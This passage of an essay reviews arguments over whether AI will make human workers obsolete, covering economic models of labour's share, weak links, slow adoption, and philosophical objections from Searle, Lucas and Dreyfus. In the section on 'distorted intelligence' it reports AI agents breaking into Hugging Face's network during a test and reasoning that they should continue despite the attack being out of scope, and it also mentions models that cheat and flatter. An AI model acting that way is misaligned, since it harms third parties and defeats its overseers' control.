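A small change to Trammell's example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the 10 units of machine output are one unit each of ten different products, and people value each as much as the single product in the original example. They then spend 3.68 on each product, or 36.8 in total, and still spend 0.37 on human services. Labour's share is 1 per cent instead of 99. Labour's share therefore depends on whether machines produce new things that people want faster than people tire of the old ones.

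This also weakens the evidence from rich households. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell pointed out that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers. What the rich buy now is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy when they are equally rich and have many more goods to choose from. Imas replies that he is asking a narrower question, about which sectors will employ people in rich countries, and that the relational sector is far larger than concerts because it includes care and education.

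Another of Trammell's reasons is that many other things may stay scarce too, as houses on the best streets will. Human services also take up the customer's time. If machines offer something a theatregoer enjoys far more than a play, she may not go to the theatre even if the ticket is free. On this view, people might lose interest in human-intrinsic goods without liking them any less.

Trammell's example also leaves out saving. Some rich people seem to prefer building ever more machines to spending money on themselves. Suppose two people each own $1 million and earn 10 per cent a year on it. One spends all her income on services from other people, and the other puts all of his into more machines, which other machines build. After 50 years her income is still $100,000 a year, while his is about $11.7 million, so less than 1 per cent of their combined income goes to human workers. A few people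 like him could make labour's share of income very small, whatever everybody else prefers.

Imas objected that most people don't behave this way. Wealthy industrialists have usually wanted to be admired, and many paid for libraries. He also expects the return on machines to fall if most people have had enough of what the machines produce, which would give the owners less reason to save. Trammell answered that past fortunes broke up because their owners died, and heirs squandered the money or foundations gave it away. If people lived much longer, or set up trusts that never stopped investing, the savers could end up with most of the wealth.

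The two economists disagree less about jobs than about income shares. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy. Trammell thinks wages could rise even as labour's share falls, and that the share might settle at a small positive level, perhaps below 5 per cent. He also warns that a few star entertainers could keep the share from falling further while ordinary workers' part of national income kept shrinking.

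Imas answers the objection that not everyone can be an artist by arguing that a good teacher or barista also makes customers feel that someone has taken trouble over them. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* is more sceptical, and suggests that getting a relational job would depend mostly on whom people knew. Imas also says his argument works best for rich countries, whose citizens can afford to spend more on one another. Many poorer countries have built their economies on making standard goods for rich ones, and machines could take over that work before people there could afford to pay each other for other work.

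## Technical arguments that machines will fall short or arrive slowly

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs mostly grant, at least for the sake of argument, that machines could do everything people do. Other critics don't grant this. Some think today's systems lack abilities that human work requires, and others think even very capable systems will need decades to change the economy, because people and institutions change slowly.

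### Abilities that machines may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, because he thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of machine. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, so a model that learns from it can't foresee the results of its actions well enough to plan. He illustrates the gap with a comparison of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second:

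16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 million megabytes

A large language model trains on more text than a person could read in a hundred thousand years. LeCun wants machines to learn from video instead, by predicting in outline what will happen next. He predicts that more text and chips will not bring language models to the human level, but he expects some other kind of machine to reach it.

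The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier, and children who are born blind learn to reason without it. LeCun also said on a podcast in January 2022 that even a distant successor of the language models of the day would not learn that a phone lying on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By 2023 language models were answering such questions correctly. This does not refute his wider claim about acting in the world, since describing how a table moves is easier than moving it.

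Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models are unreliable. He says they do well on cases that resemble their training data, but fail unpredictably on others and produce confident-sounding falsehoods. He expects larger models to have the same faults, and wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He thinks AI will keep producing impressive demonstrations, while firms find that it still needs supervision.

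Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a task of 100 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation also supports the opposing view, because a moderate improvement in reliability can suddenly make long tasks possible. Systems that can test their work also catch some of their own mistakes.

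Critics of Marcus often point out that he published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT's release. He can fairly reply that developers got past some of the limits by giving language models calculators, search engines and programs that check proofs, and that these systems are closer to the hybrid he recommended than to a language model alone. But which design succeeded makes little difference to someone whose job is at risk.

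Another objection is that language models don't learn on the job. A new paralegal is of little use in her first month, but after a year she knows how each partner and client likes things done. The newsletter Interrupted Thoughts points out that a language model learns nothing lasting from its millions of conversations with users. Patel made the best-known version of this argument in June 2025. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next one. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

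Developers already let models keep notes and search a firm's files, which may be enough for jobs where people can write down most of what matters. If they solve the problem properly, the objection becomes a reason for alarm, because every copy of a model could learn from the experience of all the others.

Physical work may take longer to automate than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is that tasks which are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the usual explanation, that evolution improved human walking, dexterity and vision over millions of years but did not select people for chess or difficult mathematics. The paradox implies that programmers will lose work before electricians do.

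Robots have done best in places that people have arranged for them, or at a single well-defined job. Amazon had about a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, and Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Homes are harder for robots, and when 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Forecasts about robots also have a poor record. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls that in 2017 a man now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months.

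Not all sceptics accept the paradox. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, called it "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 essay, according to AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*. The paradox gets some of its force from the choice of examples. People and machines can both tell whether a light is on, and neither can forecast share prices a year ahead, but nobody remarks on such cases.

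*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out what it would take for physical work to protect human labour permanently. If compute eventually stops growing, it may be enough for robots to be very expensive. If compute grows without limit, permanent protection requires at least one essential physical task that no amount of compute can automate. It is hard to believe that wiring a house is such a task, since a person does it with an ordinary body and brain. The state of robotics is a good reason to expect electricians to keep their jobs longer than programmers, but not to expect them to keep those jobs for ever.

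### Distorted intelligence

In his latest criticism, *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), Daron Acemoglu argues that the way leading companies train their models may be producing "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. The companies use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise its score on some measure, such as the number of tasks it completes. They apply it to the same model for coding, then legal work, then mathematics, and each round changes the whole model. Acemoglu suspects that the model learns to score well on each measure in ways that damage its behaviour elsewhere, so that it cheats, flatters users and gives wrong answers confidently. He expects such a system to malfunction more often as people demand more of it.

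Acemoglu's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026 while trying to complete a test. The agents wrote in their reasoning log that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that they should continue because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Acemoglu compares the technology to a car with a powerful engine and faulty steering and brakes. He wants companies to build narrower applications, each with its own carefully chosen measure, so that a model trained for legal work does only legal work.

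The economist Joshua Gans replied to him in October, arguing in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. AI safety researchers have feared this all along. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and pursues that goal no matter whom it harms. Gans also objects to the remedy of confining AI to safe uses. If governments or companies had done that from the start, he thinks, most people would never have heard of AI, and a few large organisations would have done all the experimenting. He would rather deal with AI's faults as they appear, as people have learned to do with each other's.

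Gans is right that the two possibilities are compatible. Breaking into a company's network takes considerable skill, so the Hugging Face attack is poor evidence that machines will fall short of people. His optimism about managing their faults is less convincing, because a machine, unlike a dishonest employee, could make a thousand copies of itself. Acemoglu presents the idea as a suspicion and says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. Researchers could test it by checking whether training a model for law makes it worse at other things. Even if it does, narrow models could replace people, because a firm with one model for contracts and another for accounts might need fewer lawyers and accountants.

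Acemoglu also argued in a July 2026 essay that AI is still far from having the reliability and generality needed to automate whole jobs, and that it may fully replace less than 5 per cent of work over the next ten years. Huxiu published the essay in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in April he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years. Such estimates depend heavily on their inputs. In 2024 Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points.

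### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with in the 1970s, and nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can solve equations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which equations to solve. Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's essay to make the forecast in its title.

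An economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 shows how weak links work. As in the earlier illustration of Korinek and Suh's model, output *Y* is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on all the tasks. Suppose each task gets 1 unit of work, so output is 1. Machines then make half of the tasks free, in unlimited quantities. What happens next depends on the workers who used to do those tasks:

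- If they stay put, the other tasks still get 1 unit of work each. 1/*Y* = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, so output doubles to 2.
- If they move to the other half, those tasks get 2 units each. 1/*Y* = ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼, so output quadruples to 4.

Even an infinite supply of half of what the economy needs has a limited effect, because the other half still takes human time. If the workers stay put, the general formula is:

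new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of national income that goes to the tasks before they become free, and σ is the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the limits tighter. At that elasticity, unlimited free software would raise output by about 1 per cent, since software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. If machines did all cognitive work for free, and that work had earned a third of national income, output would rise by 18 per cent, or by 50 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5.

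These small gains depend partly on the assumption that displaced workers do not move to other tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating half of all tasks raises output by about 35 per cent if none of them move, and by about 170 per cent if they all do. How quickly workers can change occupations, for example from accounting to nursing, may therefore matter as much as how quickly AI improves.

Jones and Tonetti cite computers as part of their evidence for a low elasticity. The share of American business income that goes to owners of computers rose to about 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share would probably have risen.

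Jones and Tonetti then run two simulations of the future. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040.

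The 3.6-point figure is shaky because Jones and Tonetti calculated it using ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks firms had automated each year. If the true rate of automation were half the estimated rate, their data would imply a minimum machine advantage of 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The general claim that scarce tasks limit output is much better supported than any of the dates.

Weak links delay full automation without ruling it out. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some jobs may need people for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. In their analysis, if people always remain essential for about 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people themselves improve, which they put at 0.5 per cent a year, and nearly all income goes to workers. If machines can do every task,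 growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital.

A very small share of tasks determines whether labour ends up with almost everything or nothing. In the slower simulation, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so people could live through decades of modest growth and high employment without knowing which path they were on.

Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that AI researchers and economists who disagree about growth often disagree about how tight these limits are. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier. Jones adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but bring forward the dangers.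 A system that is superhuman only at programming can't run an economy, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects will depend on how people choose to use it, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. The term doesn't imply that those effects will be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

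Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a new method or ability, such as the language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Diffusion begins when early users try the product, and continues as people and organisations change how they work to make good use of it. A model that reads X-rays well is an invention, but a hospital also needs a product that works with its records, and then has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. Rapid progress in the laboratory does little to speed up those later steps.

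History offers some support. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate's banking committee in June that American factories did not finish switching to electricity until the 1940s. Owners got the full benefit only when they redesigned their factories around the new motors. Acemoglu's example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech-recognition program that was already 95 per cent accurate in 1997. Consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems.

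Narayanan and Kapoor have since disputed the claim that everything will change once a company builds AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), they argue that AGI would be unlike the atomic bomb, which was obvious when it exploded and changed a war at once, and that businesses would still need years to find uses for AGI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also reject support from readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing. Their argument is about what happens after a model is built, so it could be right even if models improve very fast.

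Narayanan (2026) concedes more in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says the framework holds unless there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, though he still denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. But the exception covers the case that Good and his successors worry about, so the framework is not an argument against them.

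Narayanan and Kapoor do expect jobs to change radically. They think people will increasingly decide what AI systems should do, instruct them and check the results, much as workers who had lifted loads by hand learned to operate cranes. Whether this would employ everyone depends on how many systems one person can supervise. If each person can manage 20 AI agents, and each agent does as much as one employee, a firm will keep all its staff only if customers want 20 times as much work. Competition could also eliminate the supervisors, as it did at the insurance company that stopped reviewing its claims. Laws that hold a named person responsible for each decision would protect some of these jobs.

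Critics also doubt that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies. A coding agent can rewrite a firm's software so that other agents can use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. AI can also write the training manuals and answer employees' questions. It can't give itself a medical licence or make a hospital board vote faster, so adoption will probably be quickest where a firm can act without asking anyone's permission. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, is an earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. A more recent critique, *AI is not normal technology*, attributes the popularity of their essay mainly to the fact that "people would like it to be true". That may well explain its popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

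Slow adoption would give people time to retrain, save and pass laws, but it would not by itself keep them employed. Cars and tractors took decades to spread across America, and they still replaced horses.

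## Philosophical objections to machines matching human intelligence

LeCun and Marcus criticise today's machines, and both expect other designs to do better. Other critics argue that no computer program will ever match a human mind. Some argue that machines cannot perform as well as people, while others argue only that machines cannot understand what they are doing. The difference matters because an employer can replace a worker with a machine that performs equally well. A hospital could stop employing radiologists if a program found tumours just as reliably, even if the program understood nothing about tumours.

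### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument about understanding comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His main examples were programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle calls their view "strong AI": a computer running the right program has a mind and does not merely imitate one.

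Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, recognising them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people are asking questions about stories, but his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

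Critics from Berkeley gave what Searle calls the systems reply. They argue that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't, just as Searle understands English though no single neuron in his head does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

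That answer is open to doubt, because a part can do things that the whole cannot do in its own right. A laptop can run an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console, and the emulated console can play games that the laptop's own operating system can't open. In the same way, a man who memorised the rules might contain a second mind that understood Chinese, without understanding any himself. Intuitions about such a man are also hard to trust, given how much calculation he would have to do. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion calculations for each token, so someone doing one a second would need over 6,000 years to produce a single token. Searle could fairly reply that going faster wouldn't give the symbols a meaning.

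The robot reply, from Yale, is that the symbols mean nothing to the man because nothing connects them to the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for a hamburger would have something to do with hamburgers. Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some symbols now come from the camera, and some that he passes back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still sees only shapes. He also points out that anyone who gives this reply has accepted that a program alone is not enough for understanding. He is right about that, but his point doesn't stop an employer from replacing a cook with a robot.

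Searle accepts that machines can think. He regards the brain as a machine, and says that an artificial one with the same causal powers would think too. He also sets no limit on what programs can do. His thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a firm could use the room instead of hiring someone to answer letters in Chinese. Understanding would protect a job only where customers value it for its own sake, as some therapy patients probably do.

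### What Gödel's theorem rules out

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that minds can do something machines can't. His argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which derive mathematical statements from fixed assumptions by fixed rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

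His proof constructs a formula that amounts to "This formula cannot be proved in the system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false. So a system that proves only truths cannot prove the formula, and the formula is therefore true.

Lucas argues that a computer, like a formal system, applies fixed rules to fixed assumptions, so it can establish only what a corresponding formal system can prove. For any consistent computer that can do arithmetic, there is therefore a formula that it cannot establish but that a person can see is true. A programmer can add this formula to the computer's assumptions, but the new system has its own unprovable formula. Even a computer that kept adding such formulas automatically would have one. Lucas concludes that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

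The strongest reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To assert the formula itself, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If Lucas's mind were a machine, he could therefore beat it only by knowing that his own thinking was free of contradictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people may be inconsistent machines.

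Lucas answers that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, whereas people don't accept everything. He therefore thinks it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency. But resolving to correct one's mistakes doesn't prove that none remain. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply rooted in common sense but turned out to contain a contradiction.

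In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply in the same journal, C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" illustrates the problem. If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this hardly makes them cleverer than Lucas.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce, and suggested that this process involves quantum effects. Most physicists and neuroscientists doubt this, since a warm brain should destroy delicate quantum states almost at once. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas and Penrose were right, nobody could build a machine with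 the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

Lucas argues that machines cannot match people at one kind of task, but it is one that hardly anyone is paid to do. He calls the question that machines cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial", and accepts that they may do better than people in nearly all respects. He also allows that a very complicated machine might answer the question correctly. He would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine, but this distinction would make no difference to the people it replaced. Penrose's version would matter more if the process he proposes were also essential to ordinary judgement, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think so.

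### Know-how and a changing world

Dreyfus denied that programs could perform well outside narrow, artificial settings. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the way most AI research at the time worked, by giving computers explicit facts and rules. Applying a rule takes judgment that the rule doesn't contain. A driver who follows the rule "brake for obstacles" has to decide whether a plastic bag is an obstacle. Adding a rule that bags are harmless fails when the bag is full of bricks. Dreyfus argued that people avoid an endless series of such rules because they have a feel for what matters in a situation. He thought this feel came from having a body, needs and an upbringing among other people, and that nobody could write it all down.

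Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that beginners follow rules, while experts mostly see what to do without working it out. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to get worse before she can say why.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised. In the 1980s companies built expert systems out of rules collected from specialists, and many failed on cases the rules did not cover. But chess, the standard counterexample to his argument, shows that a machine can sometimes outperform experts without acquiring their kind of skill. Deep Blue lacked a grandmaster's feel for a position, yet it beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

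Dreyfus's argument about rules has much less force against systems that learn from examples. To train a neural network to recognise plastic bags, developers show it labelled photographs and adjust the numbers inside it until its answers are right, so it can pick up distinctions that no one has put into words. Dreyfus recognised this difference, but he argued in the 1992 edition of his book that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their sense of which similarities matter. He and his brother liked to tell a story, possibly untrue, about a network that the army trained to spot tanks in photographs. The network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a different day from those without.

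Language models have acquired much of this sense of relevance from text, since people reveal what matters to them in what they write. Bodily skill is a harder case. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, and that nobody could supply the data to train a machine in it. The claim about data seems too strong, because an engineer can steer a robot through a task and record the camera images and the force on each joint without describing the skill in words. How many recordings a robot would need is an open engineering question.

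Landgrebe and Smith's main argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) is that AGI is mathematically impossible. A computer can only run algorithms, they argue, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment, whose behaviour depends on context and keeps evolving. They claim that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no computer can reproduce their behaviour.

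The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over all the courses the process could take. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. After two rounds, £100 has become £225, £90, £90 or £36, all equally likely. The average is £110.25, but three out of four gamblers have lost money. The average keeps growing by 5 per cent a round, while almost every gambler who plays long enough is ruined. The average is therefore a very poor predictor of what will happen to a particular gambler.

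Machine learning depends on a similar assumption, that the cases a system handles in use resemble those it was trained on. If new kinds of cases keep arising, a low error rate in training does not guarantee good performance later. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life always produces new kinds of cases.

Some physicalists reply with a version of the brain-emulation argument, that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. Even if they are right, engineers may not need a model of the brain, just as they built aeroplanes without a complete model of a bird.

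The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that machines must fail. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who say that the human brain responds adequately to new situations "without any preparation". People also learn from a limited past and have no guarantee about the future. If one physical system can cope with new situations under these conditions, Landgrebe and Smith must explain why an artificial one can't. Their reason is that nobody can model how the brain does it, but that would be decisive only if engineers had to copy the brain.

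Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high test scores are poor evidence of general ability, because test questions leak into training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Its staff had found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems they audited, and signs that models had seen some of the solutions. The leak raised models' scores, but some of the flawed problems lowered them by rejecting correct programs. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to limit leaks, leading models solved about 23 per cent of the problems when it came out in 2025, compared with over 70 per cent on the older test. The drop is large, but a system that could not handle anything new would presumably have solved almost none. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of the drop reflects harder problems, and that bad tests do not prove their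 thesis.

### Whether machines can learn human behaviour from data

A program that behaves like a person might exist but be impossible to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, but claim to prove that machine learning could not produce human-like AI in any realistic time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and every learning method anyone will ever invent. Ingenia must find a program of limited size that behaves roughly as people do. The standard is very low. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in a given situation, a random choice is right 1 per cent of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex.

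Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, which means the time needed grows far too quickly with the size of the problem. If the time doubles with each extra item, for example, a problem with 100 items takes about 10³⁰ steps. A computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40,000 years, and ten more items would raise that to about 40 million.

The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. Someone receives example questions with their yes-or-no answers. Either a short program can predict all the answers, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to find out which. If Ingenia had a fast method that could learn from any data, it would reveal the answer, because it would do noticeably better than chance only in the first case. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists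 for problems this hard, which would mean that Ingenia can't have one.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the flaw in the proof to the words "any data". The proof requires a method that can learn from every set of examples a computer could efficiently generate, including sets that look like random noise. Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences.

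Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that the argument was flawed. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable too. But a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in particular cases, especially for a method that suits them. The ImageNet network was designed to detect small local patterns, which photographs contain.

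Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by showing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages, for instance, and no one could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people do such things with pen and paper or a computer, so complete data would include the intermediate steps. He does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like behaviour, and nobody else has proved it.

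In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could produce creatures with human-level language in a reasonable time, then their appearance on Earth was an extremely unlikely accident. The alternative is that supposedly hard problems are easier than computer scientists believe. The argument works well against the claim that no physical process can produce human-level language. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because they were discussing programs that learn from records of behaviour, whereas evolution took place over billions of years and across a whole planet.

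Even a correct proof that machines can't match human intelligence wouldn't rule out human obsolescence, because a machine doesn't have to behave like a person to replace one. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human without studying human games.

### Intelligence as more than one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence is not a single quantity. In his view, there is therefore no single human level for machines to pass. A calculator, for example, is better than any person at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, and a squirrel can remember where it has hidden thousands of nuts.

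On 1 April of the same year, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) published a parody of such arguments, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. It gives seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". In the parody, lamp posts are taller than people, but only in a narrow sense. Other proofs are that people can become as large as they like by standing on chairs, and that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone. The parody also mocks arguments from Gödel's theorem and from the complexity of the human body.

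The joke works because a lorry is larger than a person by every ordinary measure, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. But it doesn't show that machines will exceed people on every measure of intelligence. Height, weight and volume tend to increase together, while skill at mathematics and skill at calming a frightened child may not, especially in machines.

Kelly's objection therefore has some force against forecasts of the year in which machines will reach the human level, and against arguments like Good's, in which intelligence is a single quantity and each machine builds a successor with more of it. It gives little reason to think that jobs are safe, because an employer compares a machine with a worker on the tasks of one job. A haulage company can replace its drivers with self-driving lorries even if the lorries are bad at conversation.

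## Whether being outperformed would make people obsolete

If a machine does a job better than a worker, an employer may have a reason to replace the worker, but this leaves open whether the person has become obsolete. Even if machines overtook people at everything and wages collapsed, what people were worth and what they had left to live for would remain separate questions.

### Obsolete for what purpose

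Slide rules became obsolete in the 1970s because engineers wanted quick calculations and pocket calculators were faster. A tool is obsolete relative to someone's purpose, so calling people obsolete looks like a category mistake, because people are the ones who have the purposes. A role can become obsolete, as the lamplighter's did when streets got electric lights, but the person who held it also had other roles, such as father and neighbour.

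Most people already reject performance as a measure of worth. A newborn baby does worse than an adult at almost everything, but few people think its life matters less. First Things' *AI as Liberation* argues that people matter because God created them in his image, whatever their diplomas or pay. Secular defenders of human rights reach much the same conclusion.

The reply that people have lives of their own is sound, but having such a life doesn't protect anybody by itself. Horses have lives of their own too, and farmers still sent them to slaughter once tractors did the work better. How others treat a person depends on whether they recognise that person's worth and, if they don't, on how much power the person has.

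People can also come to see themselves as inferior tools. The German philosopher Günther Anders described this in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956). In 1942 he visited a technology exhibition with a friend he calls T. When the complicated machines began to move, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of his clumsy hands beside such perfect instruments. He called the feeling "Promethean shame", and thought that people were ashamed of having been born rather than designed exactly for their work, as machines are. Anders inferred a lot from one man's gesture, but if he was right, T. was judging himself by a standard that suits machines.

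Vallor makes a similar complaint about the word "superhuman". According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, she expects people to be told repeatedly that they are slower, weaker and less valuable than machines. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor argues that "superhuman" means human, but more so. Superman, for example, loves, grieves and doubts as people do. Cheetahs and aeroplanes travel faster than any runner, but nobody calls them superhuman. In September 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio why a system without empathy or self-reflection should be called superhuman merely for solving problems faster. He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

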